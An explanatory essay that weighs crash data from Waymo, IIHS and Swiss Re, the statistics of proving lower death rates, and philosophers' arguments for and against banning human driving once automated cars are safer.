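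A German motorist could try to claim a broader right under the constitution, which protects people's general freedom to act as they wish. But that freedom is limited by other people's rights, and it does not entitle anyone to drive without a licence or ignore a red light. A court would have to weigh the motorist's wish to stay in control against the danger to other road users.

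## If automated cars are safer, should people still be allowed to drive?

People should still be allowed to drive for now. Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than people do on the city streets they serve, which is a good reason to let such cars operate. But this evidence covers only one company's Level 4 cars, so it is a weak reason to stop everybody else from driving. The case for a ban would be stronger where automated cars could make every trip people need, though a ban would also leave everyone dependent on a few companies' software.

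### What the crash records show

The latest figures, which Waymo (2026) announced in September, cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, then compares that with its own crashes, whoever was at fault. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone. These are the main types of injury crash:

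| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

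Rear-end crashes improve least, probably because the Waymo is usually the car in front. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal crash reports from every operator of driverless cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit about eight times as often as it hit someone else. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

The figure for serious crashes is based on only three crashes, compared with about 58 expected. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is therefore wide, from about 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, which are more numerous, the interval is about 79% to 85%.

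These intervals don't account for errors in the human estimate. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human figure to compensate. Without that adjustment, its cars still had about 74% fewer injury crashes than the human estimate.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

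The results for individual cities are less consistent. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different crashes and periods, and Waymo also weights the human figure towards the districts where its cars drive most. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for people, but Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Average drivers would have had roughly two crashes in that distance.

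Insurance claims also suggest that automated cars are safer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features, so having newer cars explains little of the difference.

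### Is the average driver a fair benchmark?

Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis should probably compare them with the drivers it has. But there is no good comparison with careful drivers, which a careful driver would need when deciding whether to stop driving. Waymo says nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

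Waymo's cars also drive on slower streets. Half their crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The study left out freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, but that may only mean its cars do more of their driving at night.

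Another problem is that robotaxis often have nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars in crashes were empty. Among the more serious crashes, 66% of those involving human drivers injured somebody, compared with 28% of those involving driverless cars. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags go off even when the car is empty. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%. This is a good answer, because empty seats could reduce the harm in a crash but not the number of crashes that set off airbags.

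The comparison leaves out some harm. To match police data, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so it wouldn't count a collision between two drivers swerving round a stalled robotaxi. Other companies don't publish enough mileage for a similar comparison, so Waymo's record is no evidence that Tesla's or Zoox's cars are equally safe.

### From Level 4 to Level 5

All this evidence concerns Level 4 cars in limited domains. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo can also withdraw them from places they handle badly, as it did when it paused freeway service in May 2026.

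A Level 5 maker couldn't avoid the hardest conditions, and that could change the result. Suppose people have ten crashes per million miles in the hardest tenth of their driving and two in the rest. A Level 4 car that avoids the hardest tenth and has 0.4 crashes per million miles elsewhere looks 80% safer. If it had to drive everywhere and had 30 crashes per million miles in the hard conditions, its overall rate would be about 3.4, against 2.8 for people. Waymo's cars might do much better than that in snow or on mountain roads, but no one can tell from their record in Phoenix.

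### Why deaths are harder to compare

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet has little to compare. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were safer than people. If *F* is the human death rate per mile and *C* is the required confidence, the distance is:

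miles needed = −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *F*

Automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is lower than the average driver's 1.09 per 100 million miles. That distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the death rate. Average drivers would be expected to be involved in about three deaths over the same distance, with only a 5% chance of none.

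Waymo's total in June was just short of 275 million miles. Its cars had driven about 50 million miles in the previous three months, so they almost certainly passed that mark in July. But Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a fatal crash involving one of them in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit him and drove away. He died in hospital.

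The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the human death rate also includes people killed through somebody else's mistake. If this death counts, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles with no further deaths. The result also depends on which human death rate is used. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At those rates, the distance required with no deaths would be 214 to 272 million miles. The national rate includes rural roads and freeways, where Waymo has driven little or not at all.

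Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to judge deaths separately, so it groups them with serious injuries. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how well the simulation represents the road and the other driver.

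### How long should people wait for safer cars?

In 2017, Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves modelled the effect of keeping automated cars off the road until they were nearly perfect, as a cautious government might. They compared releasing cars that were only 10% safer than the average driver with waiting for cars that were 75% or 90% safer. In most of their scenarios, releasing the cars earlier saved more lives.

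For a simpler example, suppose 40,000 people die on a country's roads each year, and automated cars take over a quarter of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer would save 1,000 lives a year, or 10,000 during a ten-year wait for better cars. Cars that are 90% safer would save 9,000 a year. If a scandal over the early cars delayed the better ones by a little over a year, it would cancel the benefit of starting early. But if companies learned faster because their cars were on the road, the benefit would be larger.

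Automated cars also raise a question of fairness. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, note that a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths. A car could therefore be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. Careful drivers who switched to it would accept extra risk for other people's benefit. Sparrow and Howard think governments should introduce such cars anyway, partly because they expect engineers to quickly make them as safe as careful drivers.

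### One driver in thousands of cars

Sparrow and Howard also point out that cars running the same software effectively have the same driver. One person falling asleep at the wheel doesn't make other drivers do the same, but a software fault can affect a whole fleet at once, as it did when more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan.

Crash statistics are bad at revealing the risk of a rare fault that kills many people. Suppose automation cuts a country's road deaths from 100 a year to ten, but each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that kills 5,000 people. The average is then 60 deaths a year, which is still an improvement. But there is a 90% chance that the fault would not occur in ten years, and the records would then show only ten deaths a year. The 275-million-mile calculation has a similar weakness, because it treats deaths as independent and assumes that the driver never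 changes, while Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software.

People can reasonably disagree about whether 5,000 deaths in one day are worse than the same number spread over a century. The single disaster would overwhelm hospitals, and it might result from one careless decision to release an update. Companies can reduce the danger by updating a few cars at a time, and governments can reduce it by ensuring that several independent systems share the roads. Neither precaution requires human drivers, but human drivers provide some of the same protection.

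### The case for a ban

Sparrow and Howard start from the idea that people may have a right to risk their own lives but a much weaker right to endanger others. The public tolerates the dangers of driving because it needs transport, but it doesn't tolerate unnecessary danger, which is why drunk driving is a crime. Once a car can drive itself more safely than its owner can, an owner who takes the wheel adds unnecessary danger. Sparrow and Howard call such a person "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot" and conclude that driving should then be illegal. They also think it is unethical to sell automated cars until the cars reach that standard of safety.

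They expect the courts to act first. A pedestrian injured by a manual driver could argue that driving manually was itself negligent. Another victim could sue the carmaker for offering manual control. Insurers might also charge people so much more to drive themselves that many would give it up before any ban.

A ban would also make automation easier, because human drivers are difficult to predict. Sparrow and Howard suspect that people would learn to cut in front of automated cars that always give way. Roads with only automated cars might therefore be safer than we would predict from today's mixed traffic.

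*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (Bhargava and Berkey, 2016) also compares manual driving with drunk driving, but proposes a milder measure, banning the manufacture, sale and purchase of new conventional cars. It argues that the main reasons for compulsory vaccination also support compulsory automation. The comparison has some force, since vaccination and automation both protect other people. But a vaccination takes a few minutes, while a ban on driving would make people rely on a company's system for every car journey.

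### Is the extra risk large enough to forbid?

John Stuart Mill held that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Driving can harm others, so the dispute is about how much risk justifies a restriction. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, that is one extra injury crash every 27 years, including crashes that were other people's fault. The same driver would have one extra serious crash in more than 400 years.

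A libertarian could compare manual driving with driving purely for fun. Most people think driving for fun is permissible, although staying at home would endanger nobody. Driving to work manually instead of using an automated car adds less risk than a drive for fun does, because the automated car isn't perfectly safe either. So, the argument goes, if driving for fun wrongs nobody, neither does driving to work manually.

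This argument is too broad, because it would also let people drive after a few drinks as long as alcohol less than doubled their risk. The law doesn't accept that, even though most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone.

Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also deny that the risk is negligible. They argue that people don't accept exposure to such risks without some kind of compensation, and that manual driving should be banned from regular traffic if automated cars become significantly safer. They propose a way to reconcile this ban with many people's love of driving, but leave aside whether passengers should be able to take control in an emergency.

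Society does tolerate some avoidable danger from cars, though. Governments could save many lives by requiring every car to have a device that prevents speeding, but the public has shown little enthusiasm for this. Sparrow and Howard reply that a speed limiter takes something away from drivers, while automation frees them from a chore. That is true for people who dislike driving, but a ban on human driving would mainly affect people who don't see it as a chore.

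### What people would lose

For some people, driving is a skill and a way of expressing themselves, as Sparrow and Howard acknowledge. Verdict (2016), a legal commentary site, compares a ban with the rule that cars must have indicators, which almost nobody now sees as an attack on freedom. But an enthusiast may lose far more by giving up driving than a driver loses by using an indicator instead of a hand signal. CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020) quotes Udo Di Fabio, a former German constitutional judge, as saying that people should be able to decide whether to give up the wheel. That was his view in an interview with Volkswagen, not a court ruling.

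The practical objections may be stronger:

- **Cost.** Sparrow and Howard cite a 2014 figure of 11.4 years for the average age of American cars. An immediate ban would make many cars useless to owners who couldn't afford to replace them.
- **Rural life.** A robotaxi company can leave out a village where it wouldn't make money. Dakota Digital Academy asks whether a duty to use automated cars would bring a duty to create them. If a government forbids people to drive, it should at least make sure that they can still get to work.
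- **Privacy.** An automated car films its surroundings, and a robotaxi operator knows where each customer goes. Under a ban, people might have no way to travel by car without leaving such a record, unless the law limited what companies could keep.

A narrower rule could avoid much of this. If a small group of drivers causes most road deaths, a government could start by requiring people convicted of dangerous or drunk driving to use automated cars. It could then restrict manual driving in dense city centres, which have many pedestrians and where robotaxis already work well. The case for restricting a farmer on an empty road is weaker, because he endangers fewer people and has fewer alternatives.

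### A ban is not the same as Level 5

Level 5 automation wouldn't by itself stop anyone from driving, because a Level 5 car can be dual-mode, meaning that a person can also drive it. A legislature would have to take that choice away.

A ban on human driving wouldn't require Level 5. Sparrow and Howard say that Level 4 is enough for their argument, provided the cars can drive in cities and on sealed country roads. They assume that such a car might fall short of Level 5 only because it couldn't drive off-road, but SAE doesn't require off-road driving at any level. Their "Level 4" car would therefore be close to Level 5, and much more capable than today's robotaxis. A ban in one city would need only a Level 4 fleet that could serve the whole city.

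Sparrow and Howard expect governments to choose between two kinds of law. One would require new cars to drive themselves and have no manual controls. Sparrow told GoAuto that he would legislate against steering wheels. The other would allow manual controls but ban people from using them on public roads if the car could drive itself.

The second law would be easier to reverse. When California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, people could still drive there themselves. If driving had been banned, a similar order against the main automated systems could have stopped freeway traffic, so regulators might have hesitated to issue it. A government could suspend a driving ban within hours, but it couldn't add steering wheels to cars built without them. After some years of a ban, few people would have enough practice to drive well, even in cars that still had steering wheels.
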